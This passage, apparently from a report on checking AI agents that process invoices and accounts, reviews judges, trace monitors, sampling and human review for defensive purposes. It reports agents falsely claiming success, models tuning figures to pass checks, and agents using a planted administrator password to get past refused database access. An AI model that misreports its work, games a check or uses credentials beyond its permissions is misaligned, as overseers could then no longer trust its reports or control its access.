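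Two records can also agree because the same item is missing from both. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) describes a model that reconciled a law firm's record of costs advanced for clients with its general ledger. Both showed zero, and the model reported that they matched. But the balance should not have been zero, because the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense when they belonged in the account for costs advanced for clients. The model never opened the document that settled how to treat the fees.

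### Why the check must be independent

A check compares the agent's work with something else, and it becomes less useful the more the agent, or the agent's mistake, can influence that other thing. In the case of the mistyped price tolerance, if the range rule reads its tolerance from the same written procedure as the agent, it will accept invoices up to 5% over the order price and pass all 2,000 overpriced ones. It will flag about 100 invoices on the first day if it instead uses its own copy of the 0.5% tolerance from the signed policy.

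An agent's own statement that its figures add up is also weak evidence that they do. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of business documents and asked for accounting entries and a final balance sheet. A fixed program then ran each model's entries through a ledger. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the right balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the balance sheet it wrote itself was right in only 7%. For three other models, the gap between these two rates was 26 to 31 percentage points.

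Replaying the entries only tests the arithmetic. In a smaller set of cases, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, which a correct total would not reveal. Tumpati and colleagues also showed the models the discrepancies the program had found and let them revise their work once. The share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at noticing contradictions between the source documents. The feedback may have led them to focus on making the figures agree. A company that lets its agent see the results of a check and respond to them should therefore keep another check that the agent does not see.

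The agent should not decide whether a check runs, either. Theodoro and Theodoro's AI auditors could call the rules engine at any time, and their instructions mentioned it. In roughly 40% of runs, they still used all 60 permitted tool calls without reporting any findings. The two main auditors found 58% and 53% of the defects that rules can detect, while the engine alone found 93%. These figures are tentative because the auditors had read a file listing the types of defect in most of the runs examined, though reading it should have helped them if it had any effect. Independence means that the company runs the check after every agent run, from an account that the agent cannot use.

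### Books that drift from month to month

An accounting error that nobody catches one month carries over into the next month's opening balance. Penrose Labs, a group of AI researchers, measured this effect in 2025 using a year of financial data from a real software company. Models closed the company's books month by month, and the researchers compared the balances with those of a human certified public accountant. After the first month, the strongest models were typically within 1% of the accountant, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

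Even 1% added every month would compound to only about 13% in a year, so the errors seem to have grown faster. Public Accountant reports that the models sometimes recorded transactions before interpreting the source data properly and then had difficulty correcting them. The experiment involved one company and models that are now well over a year old, so its figures are not a guide to how current agents perform.

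Benchek and colleagues published the closest successor in July 2026. Forty-two accounting experts wrote its 160 tasks, which are set in ten fictitious companies and cover reconciliations, postings, accruals and comparisons with budget. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks correctly in all eight attempts, and on 93 tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct answer. The selection of tasks lowers these scores, because Benchek and colleagues kept groups of tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. Matching an invoice to an order is much easier than most of these tasks.

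For someone designing checks, the kind of failure may matter more than the scores. In a sample of 74 low-scoring runs by the three best models, none failed because of a tool call. Reasoning failures accounted for 59% to 79%, depending on the model. Claude Fable 5, for instance, treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Such an entry could have the right amount and accounts, so a format or range rule would pass it.

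Each of these tasks starts from a company's books at the end of one month, and the models don't carry their own mistakes into the next. The 2026 results therefore show that current models still make bookkeeping errors, but not whether those errors still compound over a year as they did in Penrose's experiment.

### Comparison with later outcomes

Some errors don't show in any record at the time of payment but come to light later. For example, a stock count may come up 60 cartons short, a bank may return a payment, or a supplier may send a reminder for a bill that the ledger shows as paid. A program can routinely check each reminder against the payment records and each count against the receipts.

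The evidence arrives late, though. If the company counts stock quarterly, it could take three months to learn of the $180 overpayment, and by then damage or theft might explain the gap equally well. Ordinary variation can also hide small errors. For example, the overcharges from the mistyped tolerance probably wouldn't stand out in the company's monthly spending. The company may never learn of an outcome that nobody has reason to report, such as a supplier's windfall.

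### A second model as judge

Companies often use a second language model as a judge to catch errors of meaning. The judge receives the request, the agent's answer and sometimes the whole trace, and returns a verdict. This takes only seconds or minutes, so the check can run before a payment goes out.

A judge can find errors that a check of the final records would miss. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) scores 477 of its 507 business tasks on the final state of the records and on side effects, and acknowledges that an agent could pass while misreporting to the user what it did. When Cao and colleagues also counted violations of procedure, GPT-5's success rate in simulated retail service fell from 79% to 58%.

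A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it receives. Mohammadi gave one mid-sized model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, and it flagged 61% of the faulty runs but also 33% of the correct ones. It did not detect faults that left the reply unchanged, since it flagged those runs exactly as often as their correct counterparts. When the same model received every step and an instruction to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of 100 correct ones.

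Even then, the judge was poor at checking the reply itself. Of four invented promises in the test, it flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model with the same instruction wrongly flagged every correct run. Mohammadi tested two modest models on one simulated support desk, so the percentages will not carry over to an invoice agent, but the comparison between the two views is clean.

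Confident wording can also mislead judge models. Advani asked five of them to pick out the runs in which an agent falsely claimed success. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification, although a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. The judges rated runs as more complete when the agent's closing message claimed success, whether or not the claim was true. These judges were older models, including GPT-4o, and current ones may be harder to mislead.

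Judges do much better when someone has written down the right answer. The judge in Benchek and colleagues' benchmark agreed with the majority of three experts on 97.1% of 1,687 criteria. One criterion in the law-firm task was whether the response gave the misbooked fees as $23,500. This is marking rather than error detection, because a company checking new invoices doesn't have the right answers in advance and wouldn't need the judge if it did. The company can still use part of the method by replacing "is this payment correct?" with specific questions, such as whether the receipt shows at least the quantity billed.

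#### When judge and agent share a model

A judge built on the agent's own model may make the same mistakes. If the agent misreads "on hold pending inspection" in a note as "awaiting payment", the same model may well misread it again as judge. Models also tend to favour work from their own family. All four judges in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, gave their largest preference advantage to agents from their own model family. In *GAUGE* (2026), a Claude judge favoured Claude agents by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to a GPT judge.

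The two judges in *GAUGE* still ranked the agents in nearly the same order, so self-preference may do little harm to a company that is choosing between agents. It matters more to a company that approves every payment scoring at least six out of seven, because a bonus of 0.75 points would lift some bad payments to that score.

Using a judge from another vendor helps, but less than one might hope. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models, drawn from 15 that are openly downloadable, judged the same claims. Both models were wrong on 13.3% of the false claims. Errors were less correlated when the two models came from different families, but they still missed some of the same false claims.

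Suppose two judges each miss 10 of the month's 100 wrong invoices. If their misses were independent, they would both miss about one invoice. With a correlation of 0.25, the average for the judges in that study, they would both miss about three (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.25%). The correlation may be higher when one model reviews another's work instead of a fixed claim. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. A second judge is worth having, but a company should not multiply the two error rates as if the misses were independent. COSO suggests cross-checking outputs across independent models, and how well that works depends on how independent the models are.

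A judge's measured accuracy also goes out of date. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) points out that each new version of an agent changes the outputs that an unchanged judge has to assess. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another, and recommends auditing a random sample. The invoice company therefore needs to measure the judge's accuracy again whenever the vendor updates the agent's model.

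### Monitors that read the trace during a run

A monitor that reads the trace while the agent works can raise an alarm before the agent finishes. Robert Hommes, whose company Moyai works on agent reliability, argues in The Next Web's *AI agent reliability requires a new model of observability* that rules catch only failures somebody has already seen. He would first look for unusual behaviour and then check whether it is wrong. Hommes has a commercial interest in this approach, but the idea is reasonable, and there is now some evidence on how it performs.

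Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built a monitor of this kind and trained it only on healthy runs. At each step it receives a numerical summary of the agent's text, the tool call and the model's uncertainty about its words. It predicts the next summary and measures how far off the prediction was. The monitor keeps a running total of these prediction errors and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold taken from healthy runs. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond, so the monitor needs far less computation than a judge.

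Dubey then compared the monitor with plain checks on the same runs. One recalculated the agent's stated total from its tool results, and another checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required.

| Method | Failures caught | False alarms on healthy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recalculated total and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

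Dubey had written the checks after looking at these failures, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54% and 93%, again without a false alarm. The check on required calls would be easy to copy for invoices. It would catch an agent that never fetches the receipt for the thirteenth invoice because it assumes a match after twelve good ones.

The plain checks require someone to specify in advance what a correct run contains. The monitor needs only examples of healthy runs, but they have to come from the same setup. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one model and used it on another, it did no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it fixed the problem. A vendor's model update could therefore fill the reviewers' queue with false alarms.

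Monitors and judges miss different errors. In one set of runs, a Gemini judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent had drifted from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted tool results, all of which the monitor caught. Neither the monitor nor the plain checks can tell from the trace alone that a plausible number, such as the warehouse's figure of 400 cartons, is false.

Detecting an error during the run also lets the agent try again before it delivers its answer. Dubey restarted flagged runs from the last step at which the agent had gathered facts. Retrying alone corrected 16% of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving it the right value, corrected 45% and raised overall success across the 120 runs from 52% to 73%. Supplying the values did no better, at 36%. The agents were small models working on research tasks and with mock tools, and restarting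 from an earlier step would not reverse a payment that had already been sent.

### 585 flags for 90 errors

Even a monitor that sounds accurate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of the month's 10,000 invoices are wrong, and that a monitor catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good invoices. It flags 90 of the 100 wrong invoices and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The reviewers receive 585 flags, of which 90, or about 15%, are real errors.

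At $6 a review, checking the flagged invoices still costs only $3,510, or $39 for each wrong invoice among them, compared with $600 per wrong invoice when clerks review everything. The greater danger is that reviewers may start to dismiss flags out of habit, because they see five or six good invoices for every bad one. If they approve half of the wrong invoices that the monitor flags, the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 45%.

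The share of flags that are real also falls as the agent improves. With only 10 wrong invoices in 10,000, the same monitor would raise about 509 flags, of which 9 would be real. A company that judged the monitor by that share would think it had become much worse, although it had not changed.

Published catch rates and false-alarm rates look quite different when applied to 10,000 invoices with 100 errors. This example only illustrates the arithmetic. The rates come from other tasks and agents, so they cannot be used to predict an invoice company's results.

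| Check | Errors caught | Good cases flagged | Real flags | False flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi's judge, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 61 | 3,267 | 2% |
| Dubey's monitor | 54% | 17% | 54 | 1,683 | 3% |
| Dubey's Gemini judge | 55% | 5.2% | 55 | 515 | 10% |
| Mohammadi's judge, every step | 86% | 0% to 3.6% | 86 | 0 to 356 | 19% to 100% |
| Dubey's two plain checks | 96% | 0% to 5.7% | 96 | 0 to 563 | 15% to 100% |

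The last two rows give ranges because the tests were small. When a test produces no false alarms in 100 correct runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence, or 5.7% if there were only 63 runs. A company would have to test several thousand correct invoices before it could rule out large numbers of false alarms.

Sending every flag to a second check reduces the number of false flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 81 of the 90 real flags and about 25 of the 495 false ones, so 76% of the remaining flags would be real. If it repeated half of the first check's false alarms, as a judge built on the same model might, about 248 false flags would remain and only 25% of the remaining flags would be real. In both cases, the number of wrong invoices missed would rise from 10 to 19.

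Theodoro and Theodoro tried the opposite arrangement, in which an AI auditor adds its own findings to those of the rules. Across 60 fictitious companies, it added 9 real defects and 123 false alarms. On average, the addition paid off only if chasing a false alarm cost less than about 581 reais, and that average was statistically uncertain. Having the same model transcribe the scanned pages and leaving the detection to the rules was cheaper. An invoice company could divide the work the same way, with a model reading each unfamiliar layout and fixed rules checking whether the figures match.

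None of this helps with the 10 wrong invoices that the monitor passed. Because they weren't flagged, the company can estimate their number only if someone also checks a sample of the unflagged invoices.

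## Sampling and human review

The monitor in the last example passed 9,415 of the month's 10,000 invoices, and 10 of those were wrong. People sometimes find such errors. For example, a clerk may notice that a cleaning firm has billed for an office the company closed in March, which no rule covers because nobody foresaw it. If the clerk checks invoices chosen at random, the company can also estimate how often the agent is wrong, including errors that every automatic check missed.

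### Approval, later review, re-performance and complaints

The FRC uses "human in the loop" for anyone who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's work while it runs. The term covers several jobs, and a person doing any one of them gets a somewhat skewed picture of the agent.

Under approval before action, a clerk accepts or rejects a proposed payment before the agent can schedule it, so an error that the clerk catches does no harm. But clerks see only the invoices that the company sends them, mostly the 2,500 larger ones, and the error rate among those is a poor guide to the rate among the other 7,500. Approvers also have to judge a proposal without seeing its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle computer files, and users' review of the agent played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic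 approval. In 31, some of them the same cases, the approval request was uninformative, for instance because it showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to approve $1,200 for the carton supplier would be similarly uninformative if it omitted that the supplier's bank account changed last week.

When a clerk reviews invoices after the agent has acted, the company can choose any of them for review, including at random, and no payment has to wait for the clerk. Because the agent only schedules payments, a clerk who reviews Monday's invoices on Tuesday can usually still cancel the wrong ones. However, the clerk works largely from the agent's records, which are least useful for finding what the agent omitted. If the supplier has already received the money and has not objected, the clerk may also take that as a sign that the payment was right.

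In full re-performance, a clerk processes the invoice from the original documents without seeing the agent's result, then compares the two results. This removes the agent's influence on the clerk, but at 20 minutes an invoice it would cost $15, compared with $6 for a review. COSO recommends periodic manual re-performance for automated reconciliations. Clerks make mistakes too, so someone else has to settle the disagreements. Both clerk and agent will be wrong when the documents are wrong, as with the 400 cartons on the warehouse receipt.

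Complaints are easy to collect and come from people who keep their own records, but they are the most skewed of the four sources. Suppose that 100 invoices are processed wrongly in a month. Of these, 40 lead to a missing or short payment, and suppliers report 90% of them. The other 60 lead to an overpayment, and suppliers report 10% of them. The company receives 42 complaints, 36 of them about underpayment. A manager who read only the complaints would conclude that the agent tends to underpay, when it mostly overpays. If the company then loosened the agent's rules, overpayments would rise, complaints would fall, and the change would look like a success. Complaints about refunds are skewed in the same way, because customers complain when they are wrongly refused a refund but not when they wrongly receive one.

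The company can reduce this bias by writing each month to a random selection of suppliers and asking what they believe it owes them, a long-established audit technique known as confirmation. Some will not reply, and a supplier holding a duplicate payment has some reason not to, but the company can at least write again to those that don't.

### How many invoices to check

Suppose exactly 1% of the agent's invoices were wrong. One random invoice would be right with probability 0.99, and 299 random invoices would all be right with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So if a clerk checks 299 random invoices and finds nothing wrong, either the error rate is below 1% or the company has had the kind of luck that comes less than one time in twenty. This is what it means to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. For any limit p, the number of clean invoices needed is:

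n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up

A limit of 0.5% requires 598. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember.

If the clerk finds one wrong invoice, the sample must be larger, at least 473 invoices, to support the claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. With a 1% error rate, the probability of finding one error or none is 0.99ⁿ + n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the sample size, and this first falls below 5% at 473.

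All of this assumes that the clerk recognises every wrong invoice. If the clerk catches only 70% of errors, a true error rate of 1% would appear to be 0.7%. Finding no errors in 299 invoices would then support only the claim that the true rate is below about 1.4% (1% divided by 0.7). To support the original claim that it is below 1%, the clerk would need to check 427 invoices and find no errors.

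| Wrong invoices found | Sample for "below 1%" | Same, if clerks catch 70% | Sample for "below 0.5%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 427 | 598 |
| 1 | 473 | 676 | 947 |
| 2 | 628 | 898 | 1,258 |

The company has to fix the sample size before checking begins. Suppose a clerk plans to pass an agent if 299 invoices contain no errors but, after finding one error, checks another 174 and passes the agent if those are all correct. An agent with a 1% error rate would pass about 7.6% of the time, so the clerk can be only about 92% confident, rather than 95%, that a passing agent's error rate is below 1%.

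Checking 299 invoices takes about 40 hours and costs $1,794. COSO gives monthly accuracy sampling as an example of a control for a system that extracts data from invoices, and monthly samples can be combined. Three monthly samples with no errors, 897 invoices in total, support the conclusion that the error rate is below about 0.33%, but only if the agent's model and instructions stayed the same throughout. A sample that contains errors gives only a rough estimate of the rate. For example, three errors in 299 invoices suggest a rate of 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

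### Ten errors among 9,415 invoices

A random sample of 299 invoices would probably miss all 10 wrong ones among the 9,415 that the monitor passed. (For simplicity, this example ignores the separate approvals for larger payments.) Each wrong invoice has a 3.2% chance of selection, so the sample has only about a 28% chance of including at least one. If clerks catch 70% of the errors they review, the chance of finding at least one drops to 20%. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the company would need to check about 2,440 invoices, at a cost of more than $14,600.

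In most months, then, the sample contains no errors, and the company can conclude that fewer than 1% of the 9,415 unflagged invoices are wrong. That could still be as many as 94 invoices. If the monitor caught 90 errors and missed 94, its catch rate would be only 49%. A sample of 299 with no errors therefore can't distinguish a monitor that catches nine errors in ten from one that misses half.

#### Sampling some groups more heavily

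Stratified sampling means dividing the invoices into groups and checking a larger share of some groups than of others. Value is an obvious way to divide them. A simple random sample of 299 from the whole month includes only about 75 of the 2,500 larger invoices, though those invoices account for $10 million of the $12 million total. Auditors often sample by the dollar instead, which makes a $12,000 invoice about ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,200 one.

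An invoice's novelty can be more useful than its value for finding errors. In one of COSO's examples, a tool that reads discount terms in supplier contracts processes a new template with unfamiliar phrasing and records "no discount". The company responds by flagging new types of template and holding a quarterly "template review day". Suppose 400 of the unflagged invoices come from new suppliers or have new layouts, and these contain 6 of the 10 errors. If clerks check 200 of the 400 and 99 of the remaining 9,015, the sample will include at least one error about 98% of the time, with no more work than before.

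That result depends on a guess about where the errors are. If all 10 were among the familiar invoices, the same plan would include at least one of them only about 10% of the time, which is worse than a simple random sample. The mistyped price tolerance caused errors of this kind, in ordinary invoices from regular suppliers.

The company also has to weight the results by group size. Three errors among the 200 novel invoices and none among the 99 familiar ones give an unweighted error rate of 1% (3 in 299). The estimated rate for the novel group is 1.5%, or 6 of its 400 invoices, so the best single estimate for all 9,415 invoices is 6 errors, well under 0.1%. However, 99 clean invoices are only enough to support a claim that the familiar group's error rate is below 3%, which leaves room for about 270 errors. A company that wants to make a claim about all of its invoices therefore still needs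 a sizeable random sample of the familiar ones.

### How well people check an AI's work

The 70% catch rate was an assumption, and experiments give reason to doubt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, such as a clerk approving a wrong match because the agent proposed it, and errors of omission, such as a clerk skipping a wrong invoice because the monitor didn't flag it.

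In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to invoice checking. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong and why.

| Error in the figure | Share caught | Comparable invoice error |
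|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% | Invoice 7731 read as 7781 |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | About 77% | Last month's charge entered for this month |
| Figure that breaks the written rules | 31% | A 2% overcharge where policy allows 0.5% |

The workers could see the rules at the bottom of every screen. If payables clerks were equally poor at spotting breaches of policy, 299 reviews that found no breaches would support only the conclusion that the rate of such errors was below about 3.2%. A company should therefore measure the catch rate separately for each type of error, because a good average can hide a very low rate for the errors that matter most.

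Beck and colleagues also varied the working conditions. Half of the workers had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure, and they rejected fewer figures than the others. Their overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. Neither a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers nor starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones made a difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. The experiment had no group that checked the same figures without an AI label, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to automation bias and how much to the difficulty of the task.

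Trained staff are probably better than online workers at reviewing AI output. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. Three of the nine that found bias did the same, and their evidence for it was much weaker. Many of the others paid online workers to make judgments in which they had no stake. Similarly, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that when an AI gave wrong advice on an identification task, members of the public switched to the wrong answer in 9.0% of cases, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The cadets were not correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. Distrust also causes problems in business workflows, because a payables clerk who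 distrusts the agent delays valid payments.

Even people who know the technology miss many errors when they check an agent's trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to judge whether a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. Each person used both an ordinary trace and a redesigned display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but their confidence in those mistaken acceptances rose from 3.6 with the ordinary trace to 4.8 with the new display on a seven-point scale.

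The study had 12 participants, so none of these differences is precise. Many participants also redid the task in the browser, which may have reduced the differences between the two displays. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. In an earlier session, a participant ordering a pizza believed the agent's log, which recorded three items added to the cart, when the cart held two. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. An invoice reviewer should therefore open the receipt and the bank record, and use the agent's account of them as a guide to where to look.

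### Seeing the agent's answer first

People are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, a form of anchoring, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Pathologists face the same problem when software suggests a diagnosis. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a way to measure this effect by recording the person's own judgment, then showing the software's output and counting how often a wrong output overturns a correct judgment.

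*Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found people rely less on an AI's mistakes when they have to decide before seeing its recommendation. Explanations are less dependable because they can increase over-reliance, and they reduce it only when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

For invoices, a review screen could show the order, receipt and bill, and ask the clerk to enter the amount payable and the account before it reveals the agent's figures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends recording the reviewer's judgment first and tracking how often it differs from the machine's. On an ordinary screen, the clerk can accept with one click but has to do more work to reject. If the clerk enters the figures every time, disagreeing with the agent takes no more work than agreeing, which is an advantage given what Beck and colleagues found about extra typing.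 This takes longer than glancing at the agent's answer, so the company might keep it for the random sample, where an unbiased result matters most.

### Fatigue and planted errors

The catch rate was far below 70% in the largest recent test of approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked for permission as it worked, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers rejected only 6 that the check allowed.

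Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but some of the decline could be because people who click through quickly were more likely to reach the fiftieth request. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its own product. Even so, the result is too extreme to dismiss. If clerks caught 13.6% of wrong payments, 299 reviews that found no errors would support only the claim that the error rate is below about 7%.

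A company can test its own reviewers the same way, by planting known errors and counting how many they catch. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted a useful set of errors in financial drafts: a figure from an old period, a year-to-date total in place of a quarterly one, another company's figure, transposed digits and a ratio with the wrong numerator. The reviewer was an AI model, so the results don't transfer to people, but one is suggestive. The model caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts and all of them when it could look up nine. It was limited by how much it could check, as is a clerk with 29 seconds per invoice.

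Suppose the invoice company plants 50 wrong invoices among those its clerks review, blocks payment of the planted ones, and the clerks catch 35. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% range of roughly 55% to 82%. The 299 clean invoices then support a limit between 1.2% and 1.8%. Planted errors also keep clerks alert, because clerks look harder when they expect to find one. The test may therefore slightly overstate their catch rate for real errors, which are rarer than planted ones.

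*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI developers' own safety reviews, proposes testing the automatic monitor and the human reviewers together by measuring the share of planted flaws that get past both. For example, if a company plants 50 flawed invoices, the monitor flags 45 and clerks reject 70% of those, the company stops 31 or 32, or about 63%, which is less than either the monitor's 90% or the clerks' 70% would suggest alone. The developers the paper examines have not published such a test of the people who review what their monitors flag.

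### How people approve and interrupt agents in practice

Outside experiments, most data on approvals comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used the company's coding agent and a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. New users let the coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for newer users.

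Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the data can't rule out less favorable explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session. In its report on the study, The Decoder stressed that experienced users give the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often.

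Of the customers' tool calls, 73% appeared to have some form of human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit, because the model that classified the calls sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. A risk-based plan would call for roughly the reverse, although approving every step of a long task is harder.

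By August 2026, Anthropic was reporting that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Like a low override rate, the 97% approval rate proves little on its own, because most of the requests may have been harmless. The contrast with plans suggests that people pay attention when a request gives them something to judge, though they may reject a plan only because they have thought of a better one.

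Anthropic cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Accounts payable also differs from software in that nobody watches the agent process 500 invoices. The nearest equivalent to interrupting the agent is cancelling a scheduled payment before its due date, and someone has to notice the error first.

### Can human review keep pace?

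Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent systems wear down the people who are supposed to oversee them. Agents generate plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeated requests lead people to approve without looking. Over time, people who no longer do the work also lose the skill to judge it. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983, because the operator is least prepared when the machine fails. Reid and colleagues use the term "oversight saturation" and add that it can begin long before a failure reveals it.

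The monitor's 585 flags a month come to about 29 a day, or just under four hours of reviewing. If a vendor's update tripled the false alarms, there would be about 79 flags a day, and a clerk working eight hours would fall about two and a half hours further behind every day. Before long, the clerk would be reviewing payments that had already gone out. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends tracking the length of the queue and comparing the typical review time with the time available. Both measures would reveal the backlog before a supplier raised the problem.

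Those who think that review can keep pace mostly don't propose that a person approve every action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. The paper also lists other options, such as reviewing plans before the agent carries them out. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Both companies sell agents and would benefit from lighter requirements. But Mitchell and colleagues don't ask for a person to approve everything either. They want agents to pause at well-chosen points and employers to rotate reviewers and maintain their skills. Regularly re-performing a sample of the work would also help maintain those skills.

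Selecting the right cases for review reduces the workload substantially. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 invoices, the difference would be 960 reviews, or 128 hours of a clerk's time.

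Much of the disagreement is about what happens as volume grows. Suppose the company's agent handles 100,000 invoices a month instead of 10,000. Approving the larger ones would take about 21 full-time clerks instead of two. Checking a random sample of 299 would still take 40 hours and would still support "below 1%", because the required sample size hardly depends on the number of invoices. People can therefore keep pace indefinitely if the company lets the number of errors grow with volume, but 1% of 100,000 is 1,000 wrong invoices. If the company can still tolerate only 100 a month, it has to show a rate below 0.1%, which takes 2,995 clean invoices and about 400 hours.

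Sampling also offers little protection against a rare, very large error. If one of the 100,000 payments sends $500,000 to a fraudster, a random sample of 2,995 has a 3% chance of including it, and the money may be gone before anyone reviews the sample. The company has to rely on approval for payments that large, and a clerk is more likely to read the requests if there are five a day rather than five hundred.

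## Stopping the agent and reversing what it did

A clerk finds that the company has paid the carton supplier $1,200 twice, because the agent read a second copy of invoice 7731 as invoice 7781. Nobody knows yet whether the agent misread one number or has been misreading them for weeks. The company has to limit the damage before it knows the cause, and then work out which of the agent's actions it can reverse.

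### Containing the damage

The agent's owner has to decide whether to pause it or only narrow its permissions. Pausing is safer, but clerks then have to process 500 invoices a day. At 20 minutes each, that takes about 21 full-time clerks. A cheaper option is to let the agent keep reading and matching invoices but remove its permission to schedule payments, while clerks schedule only those due in the next few days. If the fault began with an update and the vendor still offers the previous version, the company can go back to it after checking that it reads 7731 correctly.

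Pausing the agent does not stop the payments it has already scheduled, so the company has to put those on hold as well. If suppliers allow 30 days for payment, most payments scheduled in the past two weeks will not have gone out yet, and clerks can cancel the incorrect ones at no cost.

A sudden stop can also leave work half done. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lists partial effects among the results of faults in multi-step agent work. An invoice agent halted between recording a bill and scheduling its payment would leave a supplier unpaid. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that a request can take effect even when the reply reports a failure. A clerk should therefore check the bank's records before resending a payment that seemed to fail.

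The company should disable the agent's account and any other credentials it can reach. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, planted an administrator's password in a table and gave agents only limited permissions. The agents used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. One small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the password. Larger models may behave differently, but limits on an agent's own account don't help if the agent can find another one. Disabling the account is better than deleting it, because investigators will need to link the account to the agent's past actions.

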